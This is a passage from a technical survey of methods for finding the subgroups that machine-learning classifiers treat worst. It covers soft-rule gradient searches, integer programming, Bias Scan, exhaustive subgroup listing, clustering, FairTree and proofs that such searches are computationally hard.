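s(x) = Σ aⱼ / Σ (aⱼ / πⱼ(x)).

The weighted harmonic mean gives 0.9 for those 50 conditions. If one of two equally weighted conditions scores 1 and the other 0.01, it gives about 0.02, so one clear failure is enough to exclude a person. Gradient descent also adjusts the weights aⱼ, and a condition with a weight of zero drops out of the rule. With many active conditions, the "and" is weak until the temperature is low. For example, if 49 of 50 equally weighted conditions score 1 and the other scores 0.1, the mean is still 0.85.

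Syflow maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between outcomes in the group and outcomes in the whole population, multiplied by the group's share of the population raised to a power γ. For a yes-or-no prediction with a favourable rate of r inside the group and F overall, the divergence is

r·ln(r/F) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − F)).

Without the size factor, the search could return the single most unusual person. The auditor's choice of γ can change which group scores higher, as it does for the earlier pair that the discrimination score and the size-weighted gap ranked in opposite orders. The divergence is 0.57 for the 1% group, where 30% are accepted against 80% of everyone else, and 0.033 for the 40% group, where 60% are accepted against 80%. With γ = 1, the 40% group scores higher (0.013 against 0.006), but with γ = 0.5, the 1% group does (0.057 against 0.021).

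The divergence doesn't show the direction of a difference, so Syflow returns favoured groups as well as disadvantaged ones. On a dataset of wages, its rules included "female and low education" and "male, white and over 38". Those rules describe inequality in actual pay, so to audit a model, the auditor has to supply the model's predictions as the outcome. Syflow can also handle continuous outputs, such as raw risk scores, because it uses normalizing flows (neural networks that learn the shape of a distribution) to compare whole distributions.

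### Size factors and their side effects

Multiplying by size discourages tiny groups but doesn't make the estimate for any group more reliable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, simulated a group covering 8% of a population whose outcomes really differed, and another covering 15% whose outcomes did not. With 30 sampled members in the group that differed, the size-weighted divergence ranked the other group higher in more than 20% of trials. The simulated outcome was continuous, and its distribution had five peaks. The problem should be milder for yes-or-no predictions, where the auditor estimates only one proportion per group.

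AtomSD lets the user set a minimum group size and then maximises the divergence alone. It fits a tree that divides people into regions with similar outcomes, then greedily adds and removes regions while keeping the group at or above the minimum size. The AtomSD paper proves that if the population consists of uniform regions, a best group of at least a given size can be made of whole regions plus part of at most one more. Such a group is often a union of several conjunctions, which Syflow can't describe because it uses a single conjunction.

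In tests on 19 datasets with five minimum group sizes each, AtomSD had the highest divergence on held-out data in 78 of 95 comparisons with Syflow and three other methods. This count overstates its advantage, because the other methods were not retuned for each minimum size and scored zero when their group was too small. But that doesn't explain the whole advantage, since on the California housing data Syflow's group met all five minimum sizes and scored 0.75 each time, while AtomSD scored between 2.5 and 3.9.

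A size factor can also make the search favour groups that are too large. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Syflow's rule learner to survival times. Its method, SySurv, predicts a survival curve for each person. It scores a group by the average distance between its members' curves and the population's curve, again multiplied by a power of group size. Since individuals differ from the average, even the whole population has a positive score. On a dataset of heart attack patients, the search returned a very large group whose average survival hardly differed from everyone's. Lowering the exponent γ to 0.025 produced a more distinctive group of 470 people.

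SySurv also adds a test that Syflow lacks. The test matters because a search like this returns a rule whether or not there is anything to find. Al Rahwanji and colleagues shuffle the outcomes to break any link with the attributes, rerun the search, and compare the real score with the scores from the shuffled data. In one dataset of 136 cancer patients with 158 gene measurements each, SySurv found four groups, one with only six patients, and none passed the test.

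### Comparing two populations inside a region

All the searches so far compare a group with the rest of the population or with the population as a whole. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) starts with two populations that the user names, such as men and women, and looks for a region where their outcomes differ. In the blue and green example, the model accepts 50% of young people, the same as everyone else, so an ordinary search would find no disparity for "young". But the model accepts 20% of young blue people and 80% of young green people. A differential search that compares blue and green people could find this gap.

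Their method, DiffSub, uses Syflow's soft rules and gradient descent to maximise

generality × difference − λ × covariate dependence.

The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, between the two populations' outcomes inside the region. Generality, which keeps the region from becoming too small, is the geometric mean of the shares of the two populations that fall inside it, raised to a power γ. If a region contains 40% of men and 10% of women, the geometric mean is 20%, and if it contains no women, the mean is zero.

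The last term is a penalty that measures how much outcomes still vary with the other attributes inside the region, separately for each population. Suppose men in some region earn more than women but also have longer careers, and pay rises with experience. The penalty steers the search away from this region and towards one where the other attributes make little difference. The auditor chooses the penalty's weight, λ. With λ = 0, the search looks for the largest difference, whatever its source.

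DiffSub can also compare two models by using their errors as the two populations. Xu and Vreeken did this on the Adult census data with a logistic regression and a more flexible gradient boosting model. DiffSub returned the subgroup of people without a PhD whose capital gains were between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars. The logistic regression misclassified about 20% of this subgroup, and the boosting model about 3%. The comparison shows where the logistic regression is unreliable, but it doesn't identify the people that model treats unfairly.

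### Images and text without named attributes

Photographs and written reviews don't come with columns, such as age or lighting, from which to build a rule that defines a subgroup. But a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and similar inputs tend to lie close together in the space of these representations. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches this space for a region where the model performs badly. Each input has a weight that falls from 1 at the region's centre to 0 at its edge. Gradient descent adjusts the centre and width to maximise the weighted average of the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are.

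The user sets a minimum total weight, so the region can't shrink to just a few errors. The region is also a single ball, so it can't collect errors scattered across the space. The method found sets of related inputs without information about demographics, topics or genres.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) trains two networks instead of examining a finished model. The first, the splitter, divides a labelled dataset into a training part and a test part. The second learns from the training part, and the splitter then changes the division to make the second network do worse on the test part. One penalty keeps the test part near a preset share of the data. Another keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts, since otherwise the splitter could put every example of one label in the test part. The resulting split shows what a newly trained model fails to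 learn, which may differ from the weaknesses of the model a company uses.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) gives every training example its own probability of belonging to one of two groups, called environments, instead of defining the groups by a rule or region. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent while a reference model stays fixed. The objective measures how strongly the loss in a group would change if all the model's raw outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. With logistic loss, an example with raw output z, predicted probability p and true label y contributes (p − y)·z to that change, which is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. The objective is therefore highest when all the wrong predictions are in one group and all the right ones are in the other.

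So nothing stops this search from returning exactly the model's errors, the group that Kearns and colleagues warned about. This makes the split weak evidence of unfairness, but it can still be useful for the method's main purpose, training a better model. If the reference model relied on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, its errors are mostly the examples where the shortcut fails, and separating them helps a second round of training avoid the shortcut.

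Some recent work on images goes back to named attributes. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) audits models that classify faces by gender, using labels for race and age together with lighting, image quality and accessories. It calculates the accuracy for each combination with enough images and ranks the results, without a gradient search. Accuracy for the worst combinations was up to 26 percentage points below overall accuracy. The output needs no interpretation, but somebody has to choose and label the attributes first, and the audit can't reveal a failure linked to anything left unlabelled.

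### Unequal treatment, high error and what the user receives

| Method | What it measures | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| GerryFair's auditor | Gap in favourable predictions or false positives | A weight for each protected attribute |
| Syflow | Unusual distribution of a chosen outcome | A rule made of intervals |
| DiffSub | Different outcomes for two named populations | A rule made of intervals |
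| Spotlight | High loss | Examples, weighted by closeness to a centre |
| Learning to Split | Errors of a newly trained model | A set of examples |
| Environment inference | Different relation between scores and true labels | A group probability for each training example |

GerryFair's auditor measures unequal treatment directly, and Syflow and DiffSub do so if the outcome is the model's prediction. Spotlight and Learning to Split measure only error. Creager and colleagues connect their objective to the fairness condition that the same score should mean the same chance of a good outcome in every group, but checking this condition requires true labels.

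The distinction matters most when the labels are unfair. If a bank's past staff refused nearly all young blue applicants, a model that copies their decisions perfectly has no errors, so a search for high loss finds nothing, while a comparison of approval rates would reveal the gap. Conversely, a model can make many mistakes about a group while approving its members at the same rate as everyone else.

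Replacing the loss in Spotlight with a 1 for each refusal doesn't work well, because the last layer of a network already places refused and accepted applicants on different sides of a boundary. Any region on the refused side contains only refusals, so the search would only reproduce the model's decisions. The auditor would need a representation that doesn't come from those decisions.

The form of the output also determines how a subgroup can be checked on new data. A rule or a set of weights can be applied to next year's applicants to see whether the gap remains. Spotlight's centre and width can also be applied to new images, but someone has to look at the examples and decide what they have in common, and that description may not match the region. Environment inference cannot assign a new person to a group, because it gives probabilities only for the examples used in the search.

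## Searches over rules and clusters

None of the searches described so far can guarantee that it has found the worst group. A gradient search may stop at a local optimum, and GerryFair's regression solves a slightly different problem from the one the auditor cares about. Other methods replace soft membership with rules or with clusters of similar people. Some of them can give that guarantee, but most need continuous attributes to be cut into bands.

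### Integer programming

An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In their 2025 paper, Němeček and colleagues use one to compute the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which measures how differently two populations are made up. To audit a classifier, they compare the people it accepts with the people it refuses. The discrepancy of a group S is

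D(S) = |P(S | accepted) − P(S | refused)|,

and the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest D(S) of any conjunction. In the opening example, young blue people make up 10% of those accepted and 40% of those refused, so their discrepancy is 0.3.

The program gives each attribute value its own yes-or-no column, with x_ij = 1 if person i has value j. The solver then chooses four kinds of unknown:

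- u_j is 1 if the rule requires value j, and 0 otherwise.
- g_i is 1 if person i belongs to the group, and 0 otherwise.
- o is the discrepancy.
- b is 0 or 1 and sets the direction of the comparison.

Write A for the average of g among accepted people and R for its average among refused people. The program is to maximise o subject to

1. o ≤ A − R + 2b
2. o ≤ R − A + 2(1 − b)
3. g_i ≤ 1 − u_j(1 − x_ij), for every person i and value j
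4. g_i ≥ 1 − Σ_j u_j(1 − x_ij), for every person i
5. Σ_i g_i ≥ N.

Constraint 3 excludes anyone who lacks a required value. If the rule is "blue and young", a young green person lacks "blue", so g can be at most 1 − 1 = 0. Constraint 4 includes everyone who fits the rule. A young blue person lacks neither value, so the sum is 0 and g must be at least 1. Without constraint 4, the solver could raise the discrepancy by leaving out accepted people who fit the rule.

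The first two constraints replace the absolute value, which isn't linear. When b = 0, the first becomes o ≤ A − R, and the second has no effect because A and R lie between 0 and 1. When b = 1, the second becomes o ≤ R − A, and the first has no effect. An auditor who wants to find only disadvantaged groups can fix b at 1. In the opening example, all four combinations of race and age have a discrepancy of 0.3, and fixing b at 1 excludes the two that the model favours.

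Constraint 5 sets the minimum group size, which was ten people in the 2025 experiments.

Only u and b have to be whole numbers, because constraints 3 and 4 then force every g to be 0 or 1. The number of yes-or-no unknowns therefore depends on the number of attribute values, not the number of people. People with identical attributes can share one g, so a thousand people in the opening example reduce to four rows. On census datasets, the largest of which had almost 5.8 billion subgroups, the solver nearly always finished within ten minutes.

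Němeček and colleagues (2026) also write a program for linear subgroups, in which the solver chooses the weights and the threshold. This program needs a yes-or-no variable for every distinct person in the data, and the solver often ran out of time before proving its answer optimal.

### Why the discrepancy and the size-weighted gap agree

The same 2026 paper proves that the discrepancy is the size-weighted gap divided by a number that doesn't depend on the group. Write F for the share of people the model accepts, p for the group's share of the population, and a for the share of the population that is both in the group and accepted. Then

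P(S | accepted) − P(S | refused) = a/F − (p − a)/(1 − F) = (a − pF) / (F(1 − F)).

Since a = p × P(fav | S), the absolute value of a − pF is p × |P(fav | S) − F|, which is the size-weighted gap. So

D(S) = Gap(S) / (F(1 − F)).

For young blue people this gives 0.075/0.25 = 0.3, as before. The divisor is the same for every group, so the group with the largest discrepancy also has the largest size-weighted gap. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the rules, so it holds for linear subgroups too. It only requires that the model accepts some people and refuses others.

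F(1 − F) is also the largest size-weighted gap any set of people can have, so the discrepancy is the size-weighted gap as a fraction of that model's maximum.

A model that is worse than another by one measure can still be better by the other measure. Suppose one model accepts half of all applicants and has a worst gap of 0.05, while another accepts a tenth and has a worst gap of 0.03. Their discrepancies are 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and 0.03/0.09 = 0.33, so the first model has the larger gap but the smaller discrepancy. An auditor therefore has to convert a tolerance set for one measure before applying it to the other.

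### What a proof of optimality adds

Integer-programming solvers typically split the problem into cases, such as rules that require "blue" and rules that don't. In each case, the solver lets the yes-or-no unknowns take fractional values, which makes the problem easier. The highest score in this easier problem is a ceiling on the score of every real rule in that case. If the ceiling is no higher than the best score found so far, the solver can discard the case without checking its rules one by one. When no cases remain, the highest-scoring rule found defines the worst group in the class.

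A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst gap. If a solver runs to completion and the worst group it finds has a gap of 0.01, no group in the class has a larger one, so an auditor can certify a model as fair at a chosen level or compare two models. If the run stops early, the worst gap still lies between the largest gap found so far and the highest upper bound on the remaining groups, for example between 0.012 and 0.015.

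An auditor who only needs to know whether any gap exceeds a tolerance γ can save time by turning the objective into a constraint. The solver then searches for a group whose discrepancy is at least γ/(F(1 − F)) and either returns one or proves that none exists.

The proof covers only the chosen attributes, bands and type of rule, in the data searched. It also guarantees little about small groups. Because the size-weighted gap equals p(1 − p) times the discrimination score, a proven maximum gap of 0.01 means no group with 20% of the population has a discrimination score above 0.0625. For a group with 5% of the population, the limit is 0.21.

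The discrimination score itself is a difference between two ratios, which a linear objective can't express. But an auditor can ask whether any group of at least N people has an acceptance rate at least d below the overall rate. With f_i = 1 for accepted people and 0 for refused people, the condition is

Σ g_i(F − f_i − d) ≥ 0,

which is linear. Solving the program for several values of d narrows down the largest shortfall that any group of that size suffers.

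Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, provide the search for conjunctions as open-source Python software. Of the six toolkits they compare, only theirs has a detection method with an optimality guarantee. In their demonstration, the software returns "Race = Blue and Age = 0-18" with a value of 0.111. This means that the group's share of the accepted and its share of the refused differ by 11.1 percentage points, not that its approval rate is 11.1 points lower.

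### Bias Scan

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, use true outcomes instead of approval rates. Their method, Bias Scan, searches for the group whose outcomes differ most from the model's predicted probabilities. The bias-scan function in AIF360 is based on this method.

Suppose a model gives person i a probability p_i of reoffending, and y_i is 1 if the person does reoffend. If the model is right, the odds of reoffending are p_i/(1 − p_i) for everyone. The alternative hypothesis is that, inside some group S, the true odds are q times the predicted odds. The group's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed outcomes are under the best-fitting q than under the model:

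score(S) = max over q of [ln(q)·Σ y_i − Σ ln(1 − p_i + q·p_i)],

where both sums run over the members of S. For example, if the model predicts a 50% risk for each of 100 people and only 30 reoffend, the best q is 3/7 and the score is 8.2. With ten people and three reoffenders, q is the same but the score is only 0.82. The score therefore rewards both large errors and large groups. When a high risk score is unfavourable, the auditor looks for values of q below 1, which mean that the model overestimates the group's risk.

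The rules in Bias Scan list the allowed values of each attribute, such as "blue or green, and aged 0–18 or 45–60". These rules include every conjunction and many others. Four attributes with five values each give 6⁴ = 1,296 conjunctions and 31⁴ = 923,521 rules in total.

The method is fast because it can find the best list for a single attribute without trying every combination. Suppose there are four age bands with 100 people each, and the model predicts a 50% risk for everyone. The actual reoffending rates are 30%, 40%, 45% and 60%. For any fixed q, the score is a sum over people, so each band either adds to it or subtracts from it, and the best list contains exactly the bands that add. As q falls from 1, bands stop adding one at a time and never start again. So however q is chosen, the best list always consists of the most overestimated bands, and there are at most four candidates instead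 of 15:

| Bands in the list | Reoffending rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% band only | 30% | 8.2 |
| 30% and 40% bands | 35% | 9.1 |
| 30%, 40% and 45% bands | 38.3% | 8.2 |
| All four | 43.8% | 3.1 |

The best list contains two bands. A search limited to conjunctions would have to choose between the 30% band alone and everybody.

With several attributes, the scan improves one at a time, a procedure called coordinate ascent:

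1. Start with every value of every attribute allowed.
2. Pick an attribute at random and find its best list of values, holding the other lists fixed.
3. Continue with the other attributes until no change to any single list raises the score.
4. Start again from random lists, and keep the best group from all the runs.

Step 2 is exact, but the whole search isn't, because changing two lists together may help when changing either one alone does not. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk for everyone, and the percentages in the opening table are the shares of people who reoffend. The model overestimates the risk of young blue people by 30 percentage points. But it is right on average for each race and each age band, so a run that starts with every value allowed changes nothing. With two values per attribute there are nine starting points, and the other eight all lead to young blue people or to older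 green people, whose risk the model overestimates by the same amount. GerryFair's regression fails on the same pattern and has no starting point to vary.

Zhang and Neill's method can also subtract a penalty for complicated rules. They tested it on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, after converting the scores and the number of prior offences into probabilities. One group it returned was women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted reoffending rate was 38%, but their actual rate was 21%. The penalty had already removed race and prior offences from the rule, but it is still hard to see why a model would overestimate the risk of women who scored 3 or 6 and not those who scored 4 or 5. The search ignores the order of the scores when it lists them, which gives it more freedom to fit chance patterns.

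Bias Scan also differs from a search for unequal approval rates because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If young blue defendants do reoffend more often, a model that predicts this correctly gives them high risk scores, but the scan finds no bias. The scan can't determine whether the difference in treatment is acceptable or whether the recorded outcomes are themselves fair.

### Conditional Bias Scan

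Bias Scan compares a group's predictions only with that group's own outcomes. Conditional Bias Scan, from *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023), compares the group with similar people outside a protected class. The auditor names the class, such as women, and the method searches for the subgroup of women that the model treats most differently from comparable men.

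To look for excess false positives, for example, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate each person's probability π of being a woman from the other attributes.
2. Give each man a weight of π/(1 − π). A man with π = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and a man with π = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25, so men who resemble the women count for more.
3. Using only men who did not reoffend, and these weights, fit a model that predicts who gets a "high risk" label.
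4. Apply this model to the women who did not reoffend. The result is each woman's expected chance of a "high risk" label if the original classifier treated women like men.
5. Scan these women for the group whose actual labels differ most from the expected ones.

The last step uses the Bias Scan score, with the expected chances in place of p_i and the actual labels in place of y_i. Other choices of variable give other fairness measures. For instance, the scan can test whether women with a given risk score reoffend less often than men with the same score. When it compares raw probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, it uses a version of the Bias Scan score based on the normal distribution.

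Boxer and colleagues show that, for an attribute with n values, the exact step has to check at most 2n − 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists of values. The limit falls to n when the search runs in one direction and has no complexity penalty, as in the age example. A penalty for each value raises the limit because a value must outweigh its penalty before it adds to the score, so values can start adding to the score as well as stop. Boxer and colleagues used 500 starting points in their own COMPAS analysis.

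The comparison is reliable only if the model in step 3 is accurate. Suppose a classifier accepts both men and women at the rates in the opening table. A logistic regression without interaction terms, fitted to the men, predicts 50% for everybody. Young blue women then appear to be 30 points below expectation, although the classifier treats young blue men the same way. Boxer and colleagues test significance by shuffling who belongs to the protected class and repeating the procedure. The shuffled data would contain the same error and produce similarly high scores, so the test should prevent this false alarm. But those inflated scores could also hide a real difference between women and men, and they warn that poor estimates of the expected values can make the test miss real bias.

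### Listing every group above a minimum size

Adding a condition to a conjunction can only shrink the group it describes, which makes an exhaustive search much faster. If there are fewer than 100 young blue people, there are also fewer than 100 disabled young blue people, so a search with a minimum group size of 100 can skip every extension of the rule "young and blue".

*Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) uses this property to list all conjunctions above a minimum size. Its method, DivExplorer, adapts algorithms that shops use to find products often bought together. For each group, it computes the divergence, the average outcome in the group minus the average in the whole dataset. For demographic parity, the outcome is 1 for a favourable prediction and 0 for an unfavourable one. For false positive rates, it ignores everyone whose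 true label is positive.

Because the list is complete, the auditor can sort it by any measure, including the discrimination score, and be certain that the top entry is the worst group of the required size. This guarantee is as strong as an integer program's and covers more measures, but the minimum size can't be too small.

With d attributes, each person belongs to 2^d conjunctions, one for every selection of attributes, so at most 2^d/s groups can each contain at least a share s of the population. ACS Public Coverage has twelve attributes and about 56 million subgroups, but no more than 410,000 of them can contain 1% or more of the people. Pastor and colleagues report that 100,000 groups take around a dozen seconds. With 25 attributes, the limit at 1% rises to more than three billion, although the true number may be far lower.

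The search can't use a group's divergence to decide whether to skip its subgroups. In the opening example, blue people and young people both have a divergence of zero, but young blue people have a divergence of −0.3. For this reason, Pastor and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, Slice Finder, which stops exploring once it reaches a group that performs badly enough.

Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish (2021), in *DENOUNCER*, make a similar choice on purpose. DENOUNCER reports only the most general groups that cross a threshold, so the auditor gets a short list. In their example, a model predicts whether ten students will pass a Spanish exam and is right about seven of them. The auditor asks for groups of at least three students with an accuracy of 0.55 or less. The search works from general rules to specific ones:

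- A qualifying group needs at least 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 mistakes. The model makes only one mistake about white students, so the search skips them and every group within them.
- It makes two mistakes about the four Hispanic students. Their accuracy is 0.5, so DENOUNCER reports them and looks no further within that group.
- For students in zip code 103, the accuracy is 0.67. This is above the threshold, so the search adds more conditions, but none of the resulting groups qualifies.

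DENOUNCER reports only the group "Hispanic". The model predicted that all three Hispanic students in zip code 103 would fail, but two passed, so its accuracy for them is 0.33. Li and colleagues note that this group also has low accuracy, but their search never evaluates it. DENOUNCER therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which broad groups have a problem, but not one who wants to find the worst-treated group.

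A complete list has the opposite drawback, because many of its entries are nearly the same. In the COMPAS data, the two groups with the largest excess of false positives were men under 25 with more than three prior offences, and everyone under 25 with more than three prior offences. Pastor and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, to show the auditor which conditions matter. For each condition, they average the change in divergence when it joins the rule, over every order in which the conditions could be added. For young blue people, adding "blue" first changes nothing and adding it second lowers the divergence by 0.3, so its contribution is −0.15. The contribution of "young" is also −0.15. For the COMPAS group of young men with more than three prior offences, age and prior offences account for most of the excess, and sex for only a little.

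### Clustering by similarity

All of these methods build rules from attributes the auditor chooses. If race or migration background isn't in the data, no rule can use it. Clustering can still group people by the available attributes, in the hope that some clusters match groups defined by the missing ones.

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya introduced hierarchical bias-aware clustering in 2021. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, adapted it to audit a system that scored students' risk of receiving grants they weren't entitled to. The auditor gives each person a value on a bias measure, such as 1 for a "high risk" label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then works as follows:

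1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the bias measure has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two, so that people with similar attributes stay together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then compare the average of the bias measure across clusters.

For numerical attributes, step 3 uses k-means, which assigns each person to the nearer of two average points. For categorical attributes, it uses k-modes, which counts how many of a person's attributes differ from each cluster's most common values.

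With a yes-or-no measure, the standard deviation is highest in clusters where half the people have a "high risk" label. A cluster where 50% have the label has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one where 90% have it has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the algorithm splits the first. This makes sense because a mixed cluster may contain two groups that the model treats very differently.

The bias measure determines which cluster to split, but not where to split it. This is sometimes an advantage. In the opening example, the best first split separates people by race or by age and shows no difference in acceptance rates, but two more splits produce the four combinations of race and age and expose the low acceptance rate for young blue people. A method that requires every split to show a difference would have stopped before making the first one.

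But the method also doesn't favour splits that matter for fairness. If the data include income in dollars, the distances depend almost entirely on income, and k-means will split people into rich and poor however the model treats them. So the auditor has to choose the attributes' units with care, as with the ranking of weights in a gradient search.

The original algorithm didn't include a way to assign new people to clusters. Holstege and colleagues assign them to the cluster with the nearest centre, so the clusters can be tested on data not used to form them. This doesn't always match the original clusters, because after several rounds of splitting, a person near the edge of a large cluster may be closer to the centre of a small neighbouring one.

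### FairTree

Cutting age into bands can hide a disadvantaged subgroup. If a model disadvantages people under 23 and the bands are 18–30 and 31–45, the 18–30 band mixes them with people the model treats normally. FairTree, which Debelak adapted from tests for unfair exam questions, finds the cut-off itself.

It begins with each person's residual R, the model's prediction minus the true value. To test an attribute such as age, it sorts everyone from youngest to oldest and adds up the residuals' differences from their overall average R̄. After the first k of n people, the scaled sum is

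W(k) = Σ (R_i − R̄) / (σ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If age is unrelated to the errors, the sum wanders around zero. If the model underrates young people, it falls steadily until it reaches the age at which the problem ends, and then climbs back. The test statistic is the largest distance from zero, and a value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Since this one test covers the whole sequence, the auditor doesn't need a separate test for every possible age.

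This statistic is closely related to the size-weighted gap. The sum over the first k people is k times the difference between their average residual and the overall average. So W(k) is, apart from its sign,

(√n/σ) × (k/n) × |average residual of the first k − R̄|,

which is the size-weighted gap of the k youngest people, measured in residuals instead of approval rates and multiplied by a constant. FairTree therefore finds the age cut-off with the largest gap exactly, in the time it takes to sort the data.

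For example, suppose an automated system grades 600 essays, 40% of them by pupils under 15, and marks those pupils 0.3 points too low on average. Their average residual is 0.18 below the overall average, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072. If σ is about 0.52, the statistic peaks at around 3.4, well above 1.358.

A second test uses the squares of the residuals, after subtracting their average, to find changes in variance. If the first test has found a shift, FairTree subtracts a separate average on each side of the cut-off, so that the shift doesn't look like extra variance. An auditor should respond differently to a shift than to extra variance. A grading system that takes half a point off every non-native speaker has a systematic bias. One that gives them too much as often as too little is less reliable for them but may be right on average, in which case a comparison of average grades would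 miss the problem.

Categories such as essay topics have no natural order, so FairTree sorts them by average residual on half of the data and tests for a trend on the other half. A test on the same data used for sorting would tend to find a trend even if none existed.

FairTree combines attributes by building a tree. It tests every attribute, using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. It then splits people at the most significant cut-off and repeats this in each part until it finds no significant difference or the parts become too small. Each end point of the tree is a readable rule, such as "under 15 and writing about topic A".

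The tree can miss groups because it chooses one split at a time. If a grading system's errors followed the pattern in the opening table, with young blue pupils marked down and young green pupils marked up by the same amount, neither race nor age alone would show a difference, so FairTree would stop before making its first split. Debelak also describes a variant that shuffles the data thousands of times instead of using the scaled sum, but it builds the tree in the same way.

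### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Groups it can return | Guarantee | Continuous attributes | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Conjunctions, or linear subgroups at a much higher cost | No group in the class has a larger size-weighted gap, if the solver finishes | Bands for conjunctions, used directly in linear rules | Exponential at worst in the number of yes-or-no unknowns |
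| Bias Scan and Conditional Bias Scan | Lists of allowed values | Best list for one attribute at a time, not overall | Bands | Number of values, people and restarts |
| DivExplorer | All conjunctions above a minimum size | Complete list, for any measure | Bands | Number of groups above the minimum size |
| DENOUNCER | Most general conjunctions past a threshold | Complete list of these, which may omit the worst group | Bands | Number of groups it can't skip |
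| Bias-aware clustering | Clusters of similar people | None | Used directly by k-means | Number of people and splits |
| FairTree | End points of a tree | Best cut-off on one continuous attribute, not the best tree | Used directly | Sorting the data for each attribute and split |

For an audit with about a dozen categorical attributes and a minimum group size of 1%, listing every group is usually the best choice because it is exact, works for any measure, and also finds the second- and third-worst groups. Integer programming is more useful when there are too many groups to list. If age or income matters and the right cut-offs are unknown, the auditor can run FairTree first and use its cut-offs as the bands for an exact search, preferably on different data.

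Exact methods can also start from the results of fast ones. Němeček and colleagues start their search for linear subgroups from the group found by GerryFair or by a logistic regression, so the solver can immediately discard cases that can't beat it. A group found by a gradient search could be used the same way. Its gap would be a lower bound on the largest gap, and the solver's upper bound would limit how much worse any other group could be.

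## Proofs about how hard the search is

The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but that alone doesn't make the worst one hard to find. Davidson and Ravi (2022), in *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness*, mention 2-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each condition involves at most two yes-or-no variables. A puzzle with 100 variables has 2^100 possible answers, yet a fast algorithm solves it, meaning one that runs in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem). For finding the worst subgroup, several proofs now show that, for the usual group classes, a fast algorithm that always worked would also give fast solutions to problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

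### Finding a group is as hard as learning a rule

Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no label from a list of attributes. If some linear rule predicts every label correctly, known algorithms quickly find a nearly perfect one. In agnostic learning, the labels may not follow any rule in the class being considered, and the learner has to find the rule in that class with the fewest errors.

Weak agnostic learning has a looser requirement. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must return a rule from the same class with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ can be smaller than ε. For example, when the best rule is right 65% of the time, a weak learner might only have to return one that is right 51% of the time.

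Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group with a large size-weighted gap is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning over the same group class. Their theorem covers classifiers that accept half of all people. To turn a learner into an auditor:

1. Take each person's protected attributes, and use the model's own decision as the label.
2. Learn a rule that predicts the decision from the attributes.
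3. If the rule beats a coin toss, return the people it predicts the model will refuse.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, give an exact formula that shows why this works. Let F be the share of people the model accepts and p the share who belong to a disadvantaged group S. Predict "refused" for everyone in S and "accepted" for everyone else. Rearranged, their formula gives

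accuracy = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)F + 2 × Gap(S).

The first two terms are the accuracy the rule would have if membership and treatment were unrelated. When F = 1/2, they sum to 1/2 whatever the group's size, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 2 × Gap(S). In the opening example, young blue people have a gap of 0.075, so predicting refusal for them and acceptance for everyone else is right 65% of the time. A weak learner that found a rule with 55% accuracy would give the auditor a group with a gap of 0.025.

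Learning can also be reduced to auditing. If a learning problem has as many positive labels as negative ones, we can treat the labels as a model's decisions and run an auditor on them. Membership in any disadvantaged group it finds predicts the labels better than chance. A fast auditor would therefore be a fast weak learner, so hardness results from learning theory apply to auditing too. Kearns and colleagues conclude that for conjunctions, linear subgroups and groups defined by polynomial thresholds, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time auditor can succeed for every classifier.

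They say only that this conclusion rests on "standard" assumptions. For conjunctions and linear rules, the assumption is essentially that P ≠ NP. In a 2009 paper that Hsu and colleagues cite, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues showed that weak agnostic learning is NP-hard for both classes when the learner must return a rule from the class, as an auditor must.

When acceptances and refusals aren't equally common, the rule that best predicts a model's decisions may not identify the most disadvantaged group. Suppose a model accepts 90% of people overall but only 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. A rule that predicts refusal for that group and acceptance for everyone else is right 82% of the time, while one that predicts acceptance for everyone is right 90% of the time. An ordinary learner would choose the second rule and report no group. The cost-sensitive version of the search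 avoids this by weighting refusals and acceptances differently. Hsu and colleagues instead compare only groups of the same size. When group size and the overall acceptance rate are fixed, the most accurate rule always defines the group with the largest gap.

### Well-behaved data help only a little

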